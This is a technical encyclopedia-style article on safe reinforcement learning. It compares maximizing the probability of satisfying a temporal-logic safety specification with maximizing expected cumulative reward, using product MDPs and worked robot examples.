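# Maximizing the Probability of Satisfying a Specification versus Maximizing Expected Cumulative Reward

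## Two ways to score a policy against a safety rule

Maximizing the probability of satisfying a specification and maximizing expected cumulative reward are two objectives for choosing how an agent, such as a robot, should act when the results of its actions are partly random. A specification is a rule about the agent's whole course of behaviour, for instance that it never touches lava. Under the first objective, the designer looks for the behaviour most likely to satisfy that rule. Under the second, the designer assigns a numerical reward to each step and looks for the behaviour with the largest expected total. The two objectives often lead to the same behaviour, but not always. Engineers use both, and several mixtures of them, in robotics and in reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error.

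### Runs, policies and rules

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines an MDP as a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, an initial state $s_0$, and a function $P(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions $s_0a_0s_1a_1\ldots$. A policy $\pi$ picks each action, possibly at random, based on the run so far; a memoryless policy uses only the current state. Together, $\pi$ and $P$ determine a probability distribution over runs, and every score below is a probability or an average under that distribution.

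For example, *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi et al., 2024) describes a robot on an 8-by-8 grid. The robot can try to move up, down, left or right, but wind occasionally pushes it down regardless. Some cells contain lava, water, a drying tile or a recharging tile. The robot should avoid lava and reach a recharging tile. If it gets wet, it must also dry off before recharging, but the person instructing it forgets to mention this rule, so a learner has to work it out from demonstrations.

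Linear temporal logic (LTL), which dates from Pnueli's 1977 work, is a formal language for statements about whole runs. Its formulas are built from propositions that are true or false in each state, here *water*, *drying*, *recharge* and *lava*. LTL combines these with logical connectives (and, or, not, implies) and operators about time. The formula $\square\varphi$ ("always $\varphi$") holds if $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step, $\lozenge\varphi$ ("eventually $\varphi$") holds if $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step, and $\bigcirc\varphi$ ("next $\varphi$") holds if $\varphi$ holds at the next step. The formula $\varphi\,\mathsf U\,\psi$ ("$\varphi$ until $\psi$") holds if $\psi$ holds at some step and $\varphi$ holds at every step before it. *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic, 2021) derives two of these operators from "until",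 with $\lozenge\varphi$ short for $\text{true}\,\mathsf U\,\varphi$ and $\square\varphi$ short for $\neg\lozenge\neg\varphi$.

The lava rule is then simply $\square\neg\textit{lava}$. The drying rule takes more care:

$$\square\Big(\textit{water}\rightarrow\big((\neg\textit{recharge}\;\mathsf U\;\textit{drying})\;\vee\;\square\neg\textit{recharge}\big)\Big)$$

The formula requires that whenever the robot is in water, it either stays off the chargers until it reaches a drying tile or stays off them forever. The second option is easy to leave out, but without it the formula would also require a wet robot to dry itself eventually. A robot that stayed wet forever and never charged would then violate the formula, even though the original rule doesn't require drying.

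Both rules are safety properties, which *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as "something bad never happens". *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the exact definition: every violating run has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, after which every possible continuation violates the rule. Water followed by a charger, with no drying tile in between, is a bad prefix. "Eventually recharge" is not a safety property because it has no bad prefix. However long the robot has gone without charging, it might still charge later. Adding a deadline can turn such a rule into a safety property. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train an agent on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers, under the rule that it must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. If the submarine misses the deadline, nothing the agent does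 later can undo the violation, so the rule is a safety property even though it contains an "eventually".

### From the sentence to a product MDP

For every LTL safety property there is a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly its bad prefixes. Such an automaton has finitely many states and moves from one to the next according to the label of each step, which for this robot is the type of tile it stands on. Taken by itself, the drying rule needs three states:

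| Automaton state | on water | on a drying tile | on a charger | on any other tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry (start) | wet | dry | dry | dry |
| wet | wet | dry | violated | wet |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

The last row never changes because no later behavior can undo a violation. A plain "never" rule such as $\square\neg\textit{lava}$ needs only two states, but the diver rule needs 31 because the automaton must count the steps since the pick-up.

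Now suppose the robot stands on an ordinary tile next to a charger. Whether it may step onto the charger depends on whether it has touched water since it last dried off. Two runs can reach the same cell, one through water and one over dry ground. A memoryless policy on the grid must treat them the same way, so it either keeps a dry robot from charging safely or lets a wet one break the rule, or, if it randomizes, sometimes does each. A reward function on the grid has the same limitation because it assigns a single number to the move from that cell to the charger. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017) makes this objection to standard rewards with an earlier version of this example.

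One remedy is to base each decision on the entire history, but histories multiply quickly. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) describes an inference method whose running time becomes exponential in the length of the episode when it handles history-dependent rules naively. The product MDP keeps only the part of the history that matters. Its states are pairs $(s,q)$ of an MDP state and an automaton state. With $L(s')$ for the label of $s'$ and $\delta$ for the automaton's transition function, its transition probabilities are

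$$P^{\otimes}\big((s,q),a,(s',q')\big)=\begin{cases}P(s,a,s') & \text{if } q'=\delta(q,L(s')),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the robot this makes $64\times 3=192$ pairs, some of which it can never reach. In the cell next to the charger, the dry robot and the wet robot are now in different states. Stepping onto the charger takes the dry robot to (charger, dry) and the wet robot to (charger, violated). The drying rule now simply forbids entering any pair whose second half is "violated". A memoryless policy on the product corresponds to a policy on the grid with a small memory, which in the construction of Bozkurt and colleagues is the automaton state. They also point out that the product can be used when the transition probabilities are unknown. The learner moves the robot, observes the tile it lands on, and looks up the next automaton state in the table.

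### The objectives side by side

Write $\rho$ for a run and $\rho\models\varphi$ for "$\rho$ satisfies $\varphi$". The satisfaction probability of a policy is the probability that its run satisfies the rule, and *PlatoLTL* (2026) writes it as an expectation:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\rho\models\varphi)=\mathbb E_\pi\big[\mathbf 1[\rho\models\varphi]\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Goodall and Belardinelli show that the probability of satisfying a safety property equals one minus the violation probability, which is the probability of ever reaching a violated pair in the product.

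Both objectives are averages over runs, but they score each run differently. The satisfaction probability counts a run as 1 if it satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't, so a robot that recharges while wet once gets the same 0 as one that does so every morning. A return sums the rewards from each step, so repeated violations can lower it more than a single violation, early violations can lower it more than late ones, and rewards earned at other steps can offset the loss.

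Let $r_t$ be the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $H$ the last step of a finite episode. Let $\tau$ be the first step at which the run violates the rule, with $\tau=\infty$ if it never does. Let $G$ be the return from the task reward and $C$ the sum of safety costs over the run. Either sum may be discounted.

| Objective | Formula |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability | maximize $\Pr_\pi(\rho\models\varphi)$ |
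| Expected discounted return | maximize $\mathbb E_\pi\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\big]$ with $0<\gamma<1$ |
| Expected undiscounted return | maximize $\mathbb E_\pi\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} r_t\big]$ |
| Expected finite-horizon return | maximize $\mathbb E_\pi\big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t r_t\big]$ with $0<\gamma\le 1$ |
| First-violation penalty | maximize any of these returns with $r_t=-1$ at $t=\tau$ and $r_t=0$ otherwise |
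| Unsafe-step count | minimize $\mathbb E_\pi\big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\mathbf 1[s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}]\big]$ |
| Chance constraint | maximize $\mathbb E_\pi[G]$ subject to $\Pr_\pi(\rho\not\models\varphi)\le\varepsilon$ |
| Expected-cost constraint | maximize $\mathbb E_\pi[G]$ subject to $\mathbb E_\pi[C]\le\xi$ |
| Weighted penalty | maximize $\mathbb E_\pi[G]-\lambda\,\mathbb E_\pi[C]$ |
| Lexicographic objective | maximize $\mathbb E_\pi[G]$ among the policies that maximize $\Pr_\pi(\rho\models\varphi)$ |

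The undiscounted return may not have a finite value when it sums infinitely many rewards. It is finite when runs end or when rewards eventually stop. Alongside the discounted sum, Alur and colleagues define another variant called the limit average, which is the long-run average reward per step.

The first-violation penalty is a specification-derived reward: the designer computes it from the automaton, not from the task. Without discounting, a run collects $-1$ if it ever violates the rule and 0 otherwise, so the expected return is exactly the negative of the probability of violation. With discounting, the penalty is $-\gamma^{\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the step of the first violation, so later violations are penalized less. At $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty is about $-0.90$ for a violation at step 10 and $-0.37$ for one at step 100.

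The wording of a rule does not always settle how to count unsafe steps. For lava the count is clear, since a robot that crosses three lava cells has a count of 3. For the drying rule, the automaton never leaves the "violated" state once it enters it, so every step after the first wet recharge is also unsafe. The total then depends on how early the violation came and whether the episode stops there. Goodall and Belardinelli define a cost function of this kind, with a cost of 1 for each transition into an unsafe product state.

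Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of constraining a learner, including the chance constraint and the expected-cost constraint. An MDP with an expected-cost constraint is called a constrained MDP. They attribute its popularity to the cost having the same mathematical form as the reward. When the two share a discount factor, a designer can combine them into one sum with a weight $\lambda$, which gives the weighted penalty. The chance constraint can't be combined with the reward in this way, and Wachi and colleagues report that most earlier work approximates it or adds assumptions. A problem with a chance constraint also has no solution if even the safest policy violates the rule with probability above $\varepsilon$.

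Goodall and Belardinelli use three of these forms on a small test problem in which an agent manages a media-streaming buffer for 40 steps. At each step a packet leaves with probability 0.7. The "fast" action adds a packet with probability 0.9 and costs 1, while the "slow" action adds one with probability 0.1 and costs nothing. The safety rule is that the buffer must never run empty. They required a satisfaction probability of at least 0.96 for their own chance-constrained method, gave the constrained-MDP methods a cost budget of 0.04, and set $\lambda=100$ for a weighted-penalty method. The first two settings are different constraints, even though 0.96 and 0.04 sum to 1, because the first bounds a probability and the second bounds an expected sum. With $\lambda=100$, one unit of safety cost counts as much as 100 fast actions, but a run has only 40 steps.

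The lexicographic objective needs neither a threshold nor a weight. Its table entry has two levels, but Bozkurt and colleagues use three. They first maximize the probability of satisfying the safety rule. Among the policies that achieve that maximum, they maximize the probability of satisfying a second LTL formula that describes the task, and among those that remain, they maximize the discounted return. For the robot on the grid, this could mean keeping the lava and drying rules first, reaching a charger second, and saving energy third.

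A designer who replaces a rule with a reward would like a guarantee that maximizing the reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the rule. Alur and colleagues state the strongest version of this guarantee. They define an optimality-preserving translation as a computable procedure that takes the states, actions, initial state, labels and specification, and returns a new specification, such as a reward. Every policy that is optimal for the new specification must also be optimal for the original one, whatever the transition probabilities are, and the procedure has no access to those probabilities. The reward may favour some of the policies that maximize the satisfaction probability over others, but it must never make any other policy optimal.

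### Why one field counts runs and the other adds up steps

Verification is the part of computer science concerned with showing that systems behave as they should. An engineer writes down a model of the system, including its transition probabilities, and asks whether its executions have a given property. When the system is random, the natural score is the probability that an execution has the property, which probabilistic model checkers compute with adaptations of value iteration, policy iteration or linear programming. In RL, the agent starts without the transition probabilities and has only samples. A reward after every step gives it something to learn from immediately, whereas it can never observe that a rule has held for ever. Discounted sums also suit the theory: Alur and colleagues note that some algorithms for them provably converge, and some come with bounds on how often they fall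 short of near-optimal behaviour. However, somebody must encode the desired behaviour by hand, step by step, which drew RL researchers towards temporal logic. Sadigh, Kim and colleagues made an early connection between the two approaches in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (2014). They wanted policies for LTL rules in models with unknown probabilities, for which the standard model-checking computations are poorly suited. They formed the product of the model and an automaton, gave positive rewards to states that the rule requires to be visited infinitely often and negative rewards to those it allows only finitely often, and had a learner maximize the expected discounted sum.

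### A cautious route and a bold route

A robot that makes a single decision is enough to compare the two objectives. At the start, it chooses one of two routes to the same goal, and a safety rule applies to both. The cautious route earns a task reward of 6 and never violates the rule. The bold route earns a task reward of 10 but violates the rule with probability 0.05.

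## Small models in which the two objectives disagree

In the example with two routes to the goal, maximizing the satisfaction probability leads to the cautious route, while maximizing the expected task reward leads to the bold one unless the designer subtracts more than 80 for a violation. This disagreement is unsurprising because the task reward measures something other than the safety rule. In the next five examples, all rewards come from the rule, and the two objectives still rank the policies differently. Each example compares two policies, A and B.

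### One violation or ten

A warehouse robot must never touch a shelf. Policy A takes it round a tight corner, where it brushes a shelf once with probability 0.2. Policy B takes it down a narrow aisle, where with probability 0.05 it drifts off course and touches the shelves ten times. On all other runs the robot touches no shelves.

The satisfaction probability is 0.8 for A and 0.95 for B, so maximizing it selects B. If the reward is $-1$ for every touch, the expected return is $-0.2\times 1=-0.2$ for A and $-0.05\times 10=-0.5$ for B, so maximizing the expected return selects A.

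The objectives disagree because violations can repeat within a run. The expected number of violations is the probability of any violation multiplied by the average number of violations in runs that have at least one. B's probability is a quarter of A's, so the objectives disagree when B's bad runs average more than four touches. Wachi and colleagues bound one score by the other: the probability that a run enters an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. This follows from Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The two sides are equal for A, since no run contains two touches. For B they are 0.05 and 0.5. The inequality holds for each policy separately, so it doesn't determine which of two policies ranks higher.

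If the first touch shuts the warehouse for the day, optimizing the count is riskier, because it leads to a shutdown four times as often. If every touch instead needs the same repair, optimizing the probability is riskier, because it leads to 2.5 times as many repairs.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, objects to budgets on expected total cost because a policy can keep within them and still produce "short bursts of unsafe behavior". Policy B does this while meeting a budget of 0.5 touches per run, which a policy that touched a shelf once in every second run would also meet. The objection is sound, but maximizing the satisfaction probability doesn't solve the problem, since in this example it selects Policy B.

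A count also treats all violations as equally bad. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) argue that some applications should limit the largest single cost in a run, because one severe violation can be catastrophic even when the total cost is small. Suppose one run has ten scrapes that cost 1 each and another has a single crash that costs 8. The run with the crash has a lower total cost (8 against 10) and fewer violations (1 against 10), but a higher peak cost (8 against 1). Both runs get a pass/fail score of 0.

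### A late failure or an early one

Next, take the first-violation penalty with a discount factor of 0.9. Policy A violates the rule at step 1 with probability 0.1. Policy B violates it at step 10 with probability 0.2. The expected penalties are

$$0.1\times 0.9=0.09\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2\times 0.9^{10}\approx 0.070,$$

so maximizing the return selects B, which fails twice as often. Here the return is the riskier objective. A failing run fails exactly once under either policy, and B's only advantage is that its failures come nine steps later. At a discount factor of 0.9, seven steps of delay are already enough to cut a penalty by more than half. With a discount factor above about 0.926, the penalty for B would be the larger one and the two objectives would agree.

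In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) build the same preference into the logic. In their discounted LTL, a formula has a value between 0 and 1 on each run, whereas in ordinary LTL it is only true or false. "Always $p$" has the value 1 if $p$ never fails and $1-\lambda^n$ if it first fails at step $n$, where $\lambda$ is the discount factor. This is the first-violation penalty plus 1, so in this example A scores 0.91 and B scores about 0.93. They say the optimal policy delays failure as long as possible, and they consider this desirable when a rule can't be kept forever.

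B really is safer if discounting represents a chance that the robot is shut down before each step. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) shows that a discounted reward has the same expected value as an undiscounted one in a process that can stop at random. Suppose that before each step there is a 0.1 chance that someone switches the robot off for unrelated reasons. A then has a probability of 0.09 of violating the rule before shutdown, and B has a probability of 0.070. For such a robot, the discounted penalty equals the probability of violating the rule. This is not true for a robot that will certainly run for ten steps, and many designers choose a discount factor to help the learning algorithm, not to model a shutdown.

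Chatterjee and colleagues study a problem in which the agent must reach a target set before it leaves a safe set. The agent receives a positive reward when it succeeds, so discounting favours reaching the target early. Suppose one policy is certain to reach the target at step 20, while another reaches it at step 2 with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends up in the unsafe region. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first has an expected return of $0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$ and the second $0.5\times 0.9^2\approx 0.41$. Maximizing expected return again favours the riskier policy, this time because an early success is worth so much more than a late one. They also point out that this objective does not account for how long the agent lasts in failed runs.

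### Certain failure, sooner or later

Some machines eventually break down under any policy. Suppose policy A violates the rule with probability 0.001 at each step, and policy B with probability 0.1. A policy with violation probability $h$ per step (its hazard) gets through $n$ steps safely with probability $(1-h)^n$, which tends to zero for both policies as $n$ grows. Both therefore have probability zero of staying safe forever, so they are tied when ranked by satisfaction probability.

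A reward of 1 for each safe step separates them. With discount factor $\gamma$, the expected return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(1-h)^t=\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-h)}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ this is about 91 for A and 9.2 for B. The table adds two smaller hazards and two other scores.

| Hazard per step | Probability of staying safe forever | Probability of 100 more safe steps | Expected number of safe steps | Expected discounted return |
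|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | infinite | 100 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0.999 | 100,000 | 99.9 |
| 0.001 (policy A) | 0 | 0.905 | 1,000 | 91.0 |
| 0.1 (policy B) | 0 | 0.00003 | 10 | 9.2 |

The two objectives disagree here because the horizon is infinite. Any positive hazard then makes eventual failure certain, so the probability of satisfying the specification is the same whether a policy fails after ten steps or after a thousand. Maximizing this probability is the riskier objective, because a planner that does so can return B as an optimal policy. A specification with a deadline would avoid the tie, as the third column shows.

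Such ties also occur outside toy models. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove a general result for systems subject to random disturbances, such as a drone in gusts of wind. They assume that the motion depends continuously on the state and the disturbance, that the safe region is closed and bounded, and that the disturbances are independent draws from one distribution whose possible values fill a known closed and bounded set. Then some starting state has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the safe region contains a robust invariant set, meaning a set of states that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. If no such set exists under any controller being considered, every controller has zero probability of staying safe forever from every starting state, so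 the satisfaction probability ranks them all equal.

The first two rows of the table show the opposite weakness. Alur, Bastani and colleagues describe a model with one safe state and two actions, one harmless and the other with a small hazard $\delta$ at each step. Always choosing the harmless action keeps the run safe forever with probability 1, while always choosing the other gives probability 0, however small $\delta$ is. When $\delta$ is small, the two choices have almost the same discounted score. The satisfaction probability of always choosing the hazardous action therefore drops from 1 to 0 when the hazard rises from zero to one in a hundred thousand, and stays at 0 when the hazard rises to one in ten.

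Rewarding safe steps does not break the tie between A and B if the objective is the long-run average reward, where each step gives a reward of 1 until the first failure and 0 from then on. A run that never fails has an average of 1. A run that fails at step $t$ has an average of $t/T$ over its first $T$ steps, which goes to 0 as $T$ grows. The expected long-run average therefore equals the probability of never failing, as a proof in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) shows, and this probability is the same for A and B.

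*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a discounted reward of 1 per safe step and a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$ at failure, and derives a lower bound on the expected time to failure from the expected return. At a discount factor of 0.99, policy B has a return of about $-82$ and a bound of 9.6 steps, close to the true value of 10. Policy A has a return of about 82 and a bound of roughly 240 steps, but the true value is 1,000. The bounds rank the two policies correctly, but discounting gives little weight to what happens after the first few hundred steps.

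Rewarding every safe step can also lead an agent to put off a good ending. For example, a robot near a charger can go there in one step, which succeeds with probability 0.99 and otherwise sends it over a ledge, or it can wait, with a 0.01 chance of slipping over the ledge at each step. The run ends at the charger or at the bottom. With an undiscounted reward of 1 for the charger, $-1$ for a fall and 0 otherwise, going has an expected total reward of 0.98 and waiting forever has $-1$. If we add 1 to every reward, the charger gives 2, a fall gives 0 and every step before the end gives 1. Going then has an expected total of $1+0.99\times 2=2.98$. Waiting has 100, because that is the expected number of steps before the fall, so the robot waits until it falls. Chatterjee and colleagues make the general point that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy when all runs have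 the same length, but can change it drastically when the agent's actions decide when a run ends.

### Two deliveries for certain, or a small chance of three

A courier robot must make three deliveries before noon. Like the diver rule in Seaquest, this requirement is a safety property because it has a deadline. Policy A always makes two deliveries. Policy B takes a shortcut that lets the robot make all three deliveries one time in ten and none otherwise.

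A never satisfies the rule and B satisfies it with probability 0.1, so maximizing the probability selects B. With a reward of 1 per delivery, A has an expected return of 2 and B of 0.3, so maximizing the return selects A. The objectives disagree because they treat partial success differently. Two deliveries earn two thirds of the full return but count the same as none toward the satisfaction probability. Maximizing the probability is clearly riskier, since it would still select B if the shortcut worked one time in a thousand, whereas maximizing the expected return selects B only if the shortcut works more than two times in three.

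Maximizing expected total reward isn't inherently cautious, however. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a policy that reliably collects a reward of 5 with one that collects 11 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. The gamble has the higher expected reward, 5.5, although a person might well prefer the sure 5. A pass/fail rule can favor either policy, depending on whether the sure 5 meets its threshold. If the threshold is 5, the sure policy satisfies the rule with probability 1 and the gamble with probability 0.5. Raising the threshold to 6 reduces the sure policy's probability to 0 and leaves the gamble's at 0.5. Portfolio problems have this structure too. Chatterjee and colleagues mention an investor who wants to reach a target level of wealth without falling below a baseline.

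Economists model aversion to gambles by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to the amount gained, so that each further unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that a designer cannot achieve this effect by replacing one Markov reward function with another and still summing the rewards, if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Markov rewards depend only on the current state and action. If two such reward functions rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions in the same order, one return is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. This rules out the exponential, quadratic and logarithmic utility functions that economists commonly use. Intuitively, a memoryless policy can always maximize an expected sum of Markov rewards, whereas a risk-averse agent's willingness to gamble may depend on how much it has already collected.

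The theorem does not directly cover the courier. It concerns changes that preserve the order of the returns, whereas a pass/fail score gives zero, one and two deliveries the same value. It also holds the set of states fixed. In a product MDP whose state includes the number of deliveries so far and the time left, a designer can give a reward of 1 for the third delivery before noon and 0 for everything else. The undiscounted expected return then equals the satisfaction probability. Skalse and Abate allow for such an exception. In a tree-shaped MDP, where each state can be reached in only one way, a second reward function can transform the return however the designer likes. They object that the designer would have to know the environment in detail and that the resulting reward would not carry over to a different one. This objection applies less to the courier, because the automaton that counts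 deliveries comes from the rule and works on any map.

### After the first violation

In this version of the warehouse example, both policies touch a shelf with probability 0.05. After the first touch, A backs away at once, while B continues down the aisle and touches the shelves nine more times. Both policies have a satisfaction probability of 0.95, so they tie on that objective. With a reward of $-1$ per touch, the expected return is $-0.05$ for A and $-0.5$ for B, so A is better on expected return.

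The satisfaction probability is the riskier objective here because once the run has broken the rule, every continuation has a satisfaction probability of zero, and the planner has no reason to prefer one over another. Policy B has the same numbers here as in the first example. Maximizing the probability selected it there for its low chance of any violation, but would have given the planner no reason to shorten the burst, even if it could have backed away without any drawback.

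Chatterjee and colleagues build this into their definitions. They define a policy only for states inside the safe set and outside the target, and once the process leaves these states, "the task of our control policy is over". That is reasonable for their example of aircraft that must avoid collisions, but less so for a robot that has scraped a shelf and still has half an aisle ahead of it.

A reward doesn't automatically fix this. The first-violation penalty applies only once, so nothing the robot does after the first touch affects it. Counting the steps that the drying rule's automaton spends in "violated" has the same problem, because the count keeps rising whether the robot behaves well or badly. To discourage a second wet recharge, the designer has to restart the automaton after the first and count each new violation separately.

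Counting new violations can also help a learner. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (2020) sums the violations in each episode and calls this a "more fine-grained learning signal" than a binary reward for satisfaction or violation. Early in training, when nearly every episode breaks the rule, a binary reward is almost always 0, but a count still gives the learner a better score for three violations than for thirty.

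### Why the rankings differ

A short formula covers all five examples. Let $p$ be a policy's satisfaction probability, $g_{\text{sat}}$ the average return on its satisfying runs and $g_{\text{viol}}$ the average return on its violating runs. Then

$$\mathbb E_\pi[G]=p\,g_{\text{sat}}+(1-p)\,g_{\text{viol}}.$$

If $g_{\text{sat}}$ and $g_{\text{viol}}$ did not vary between policies, and $g_{\text{sat}} > g_{\text{viol}}$, the expected return would increase with $p$ and the two objectives would always agree. They can disagree when these averages vary between policies. In the table, a dash means the policy has no runs of that kind.

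| Example | $p$ for A and B | $g_{\text{sat}}$ for A and B | $g_{\text{viol}}$ for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation or ten | 0.8, 0.95 | 0, 0 | $-1$, $-10$ |
| Early or late failure | 0.9, 0.8 | 0, 0 | $-0.90$, $-0.35$ |
| Certain failure | 0, 0 | –, – | 91, 9.2 |
| Three deliveries by noon | 0, 0.1 | –, 3 | 2, 0 |
| After the first violation | 0.95, 0.95 | 0, 0 | $-1$, $-10$ |

In every row, the two objectives differ in how they score violating runs. The satisfaction probability counts each of these runs as zero, while the return depends on how severe the violation was, when it happened, how much of the task the robot had done, and what the robot did afterward.

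Satisfying runs can differ as well, and this produces a split of another kind. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, consider rules that require an agent to visit certain "accepting" states again and again forever, for instance to patrol between two zones while avoiding a third. A common reward pays 1 for each accepting visit. In their example, action A leads for certain to a loop with an accepting visit every second step. Action B leads with probability $\alpha$ to a loop with an accepting visit at every step, and otherwise to a sink, a state that the agent can't leave and where the rule is broken for good. The expected discounted returns are

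$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}\ \text{for A}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\ \text{for B}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.8$, the expected returns of A and B are about 5.3 and 8. Maximizing the return therefore selects B, which has a one-in-five chance of breaking the rule, even though A is certain to satisfy it. *DeepLTL* (2024) repeats the example with a 0.01 chance of entering the sink.

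Voloshin and colleagues say that B wins whenever $\alpha$ is above one half, for any discount factor. But their formula gives a threshold of $1/(1+\gamma)$, which is two thirds at $\gamma=0.5$ and approaches one half only as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A higher discount factor therefore lowers the threshold and makes this split more likely, whereas in the example of early and late failure it removed the split. Voloshin and colleagues' remedy is to discount only at accepting visits, which gives both loops the same value.

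In the five examples other than the patrol, every run that satisfies the rule earns the same return, and every run that violates it earns less. A policy that satisfies the rule with certainty therefore has the highest possible expected return, and any policy that might violate it has a lower one. If such a certain policy exists, both objectives lead to policies that never break the rule. *Synthesizing Safe Policies* contains the special case for counts, in which the total cost of an episode is zero exactly when no state in it violates the rule. The objectives disagree in these five examples only because no available policy is perfectly safe. In the patrol, runs that satisfy the rule earn different amounts, and the agent gives up certain success for a higher expected return.

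Which objective is more cautious depends on how caution is defined. Maximizing the satisfaction probability is the most cautious choice by definition if caution means a low chance of any violation, while minimizing the expected number of violations is the most cautious if it means few violations on average. The question is nontrivial only when harm is measured by something outside both objectives, and the examples show that either objective can then be the less cautious one. Maximizing a discounted return can double the failure rate to delay failure by nine steps. Maximizing the satisfaction probability can lead to failure after ten steps when it could have been delayed for a thousand, or risk two certain deliveries for a one-in-ten chance of a third.

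Published comparisons of the corresponding constraints also disagree. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls a limit on cumulative cost a "more lenient form" of a limit on the violation probability, but the inequality in Wachi and colleagues' survey implies that a limit on the undiscounted number of unsafe steps is stricter than a limit on the violation probability at the same threshold. Wachi and colleagues also expect formulations that require safety with probability 1 to be safer than formulations based on averages, though usually to earn less reward. The five examples are compatible with this, because requiring probability 1 would rule out both policies in each of them.

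## Theorems that recover the probability from a reward

The surest way to make a reward rank policies by satisfaction probability is to give every satisfying run the same return and every violating run the same lower return. A designer can do this exactly for some specifications, without knowing how the environment behaves, but can only approximate it for others. How accurate the approximation must be depends on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know.

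### A penalty that a run can incur only once

The undiscounted first-violation penalty is an exact case. With $\tau$ again the step of the first violation,

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} r_t\Big]=-\mathbb E_\pi\big[\mathbf 1[\tau<\infty]\big]=-\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\tau<\infty)=-\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\rho\not\models\varphi).$$

The first equality holds because a run incurs the penalty at most once. The last equality requires $\varphi$ to be a safety property, meaning that every run that violates $\varphi$ has a step at which the violation becomes final. A run that violates "eventually recharge" has no such step, so the designer would have nowhere to apply the penalty.

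The derivation doesn't use the transition probabilities, so the penalty meets Alur and colleagues' definition of an optimality-preserving translation, provided that the learner maximizes the undiscounted sum.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) represents everything unsafe by two states so that a failure is counted only once. A two-legged robot that falls over enters the first state, which has a cost of 1, and at the next step moves to the second, which has a cost of 0 and no exit. The expected total cost over any number of steps is then the probability of falling within those steps. The model assumes that a robot can't return from an unsafe state. In a product MDP, this assumption doesn't change the probability of a violation, because the automaton stays in "violated" even if the robot itself keeps moving.

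One reason to discount the penalty, even though the undiscounted version is exact, is that common learning algorithms can get stuck without discounting. Q-learning, for example, keeps a table with an estimated return for each state and action, and after each step it moves one entry towards the reward just received plus the best estimate at the next state. Suppose a robot can drive around on safe tiles forever, so that the correct entry for each of those moves is 0, but the table starts at $-1$ everywhere. Each update then moves an entry of $-1$ towards $0+(-1)=-1$, and the table never changes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target would be $-0.99$, and repeated updates would make the entries converge to 0. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), describe the same failure for a reward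 that the agent gets on reaching a target. If all entries start at 1, Q-learning can't lower any of them.

### A reward at the end of the episode

The exact result extends beyond safety properties when every run ends after a bounded number of steps, because every rule is then either satisfied or violated by the end of the episode. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses this for several agents that share an environment and each have their own rule. It expresses each rule in a version of LTL for finite sequences and converts it into a finite automaton. In one of the paper's pursuit games, the rule is that an intruder must eventually breach and no collision may ever happen, so the automaton tracks whether each event has occurred. When the episode stops, the agent receives 1 if its automaton is in an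 accepting state and 0 otherwise, so its expected return equals the probability that its rule is satisfied.

For this to work with memoryless strategies, the state must include every agent's automaton state and the time elapsed. Tracking time lets an agent act differently with three steps left than with thirty. Adalat and colleagues prove that memoryless strategies on this larger product achieve the same satisfaction probabilities as the strategies they allow in the original game.

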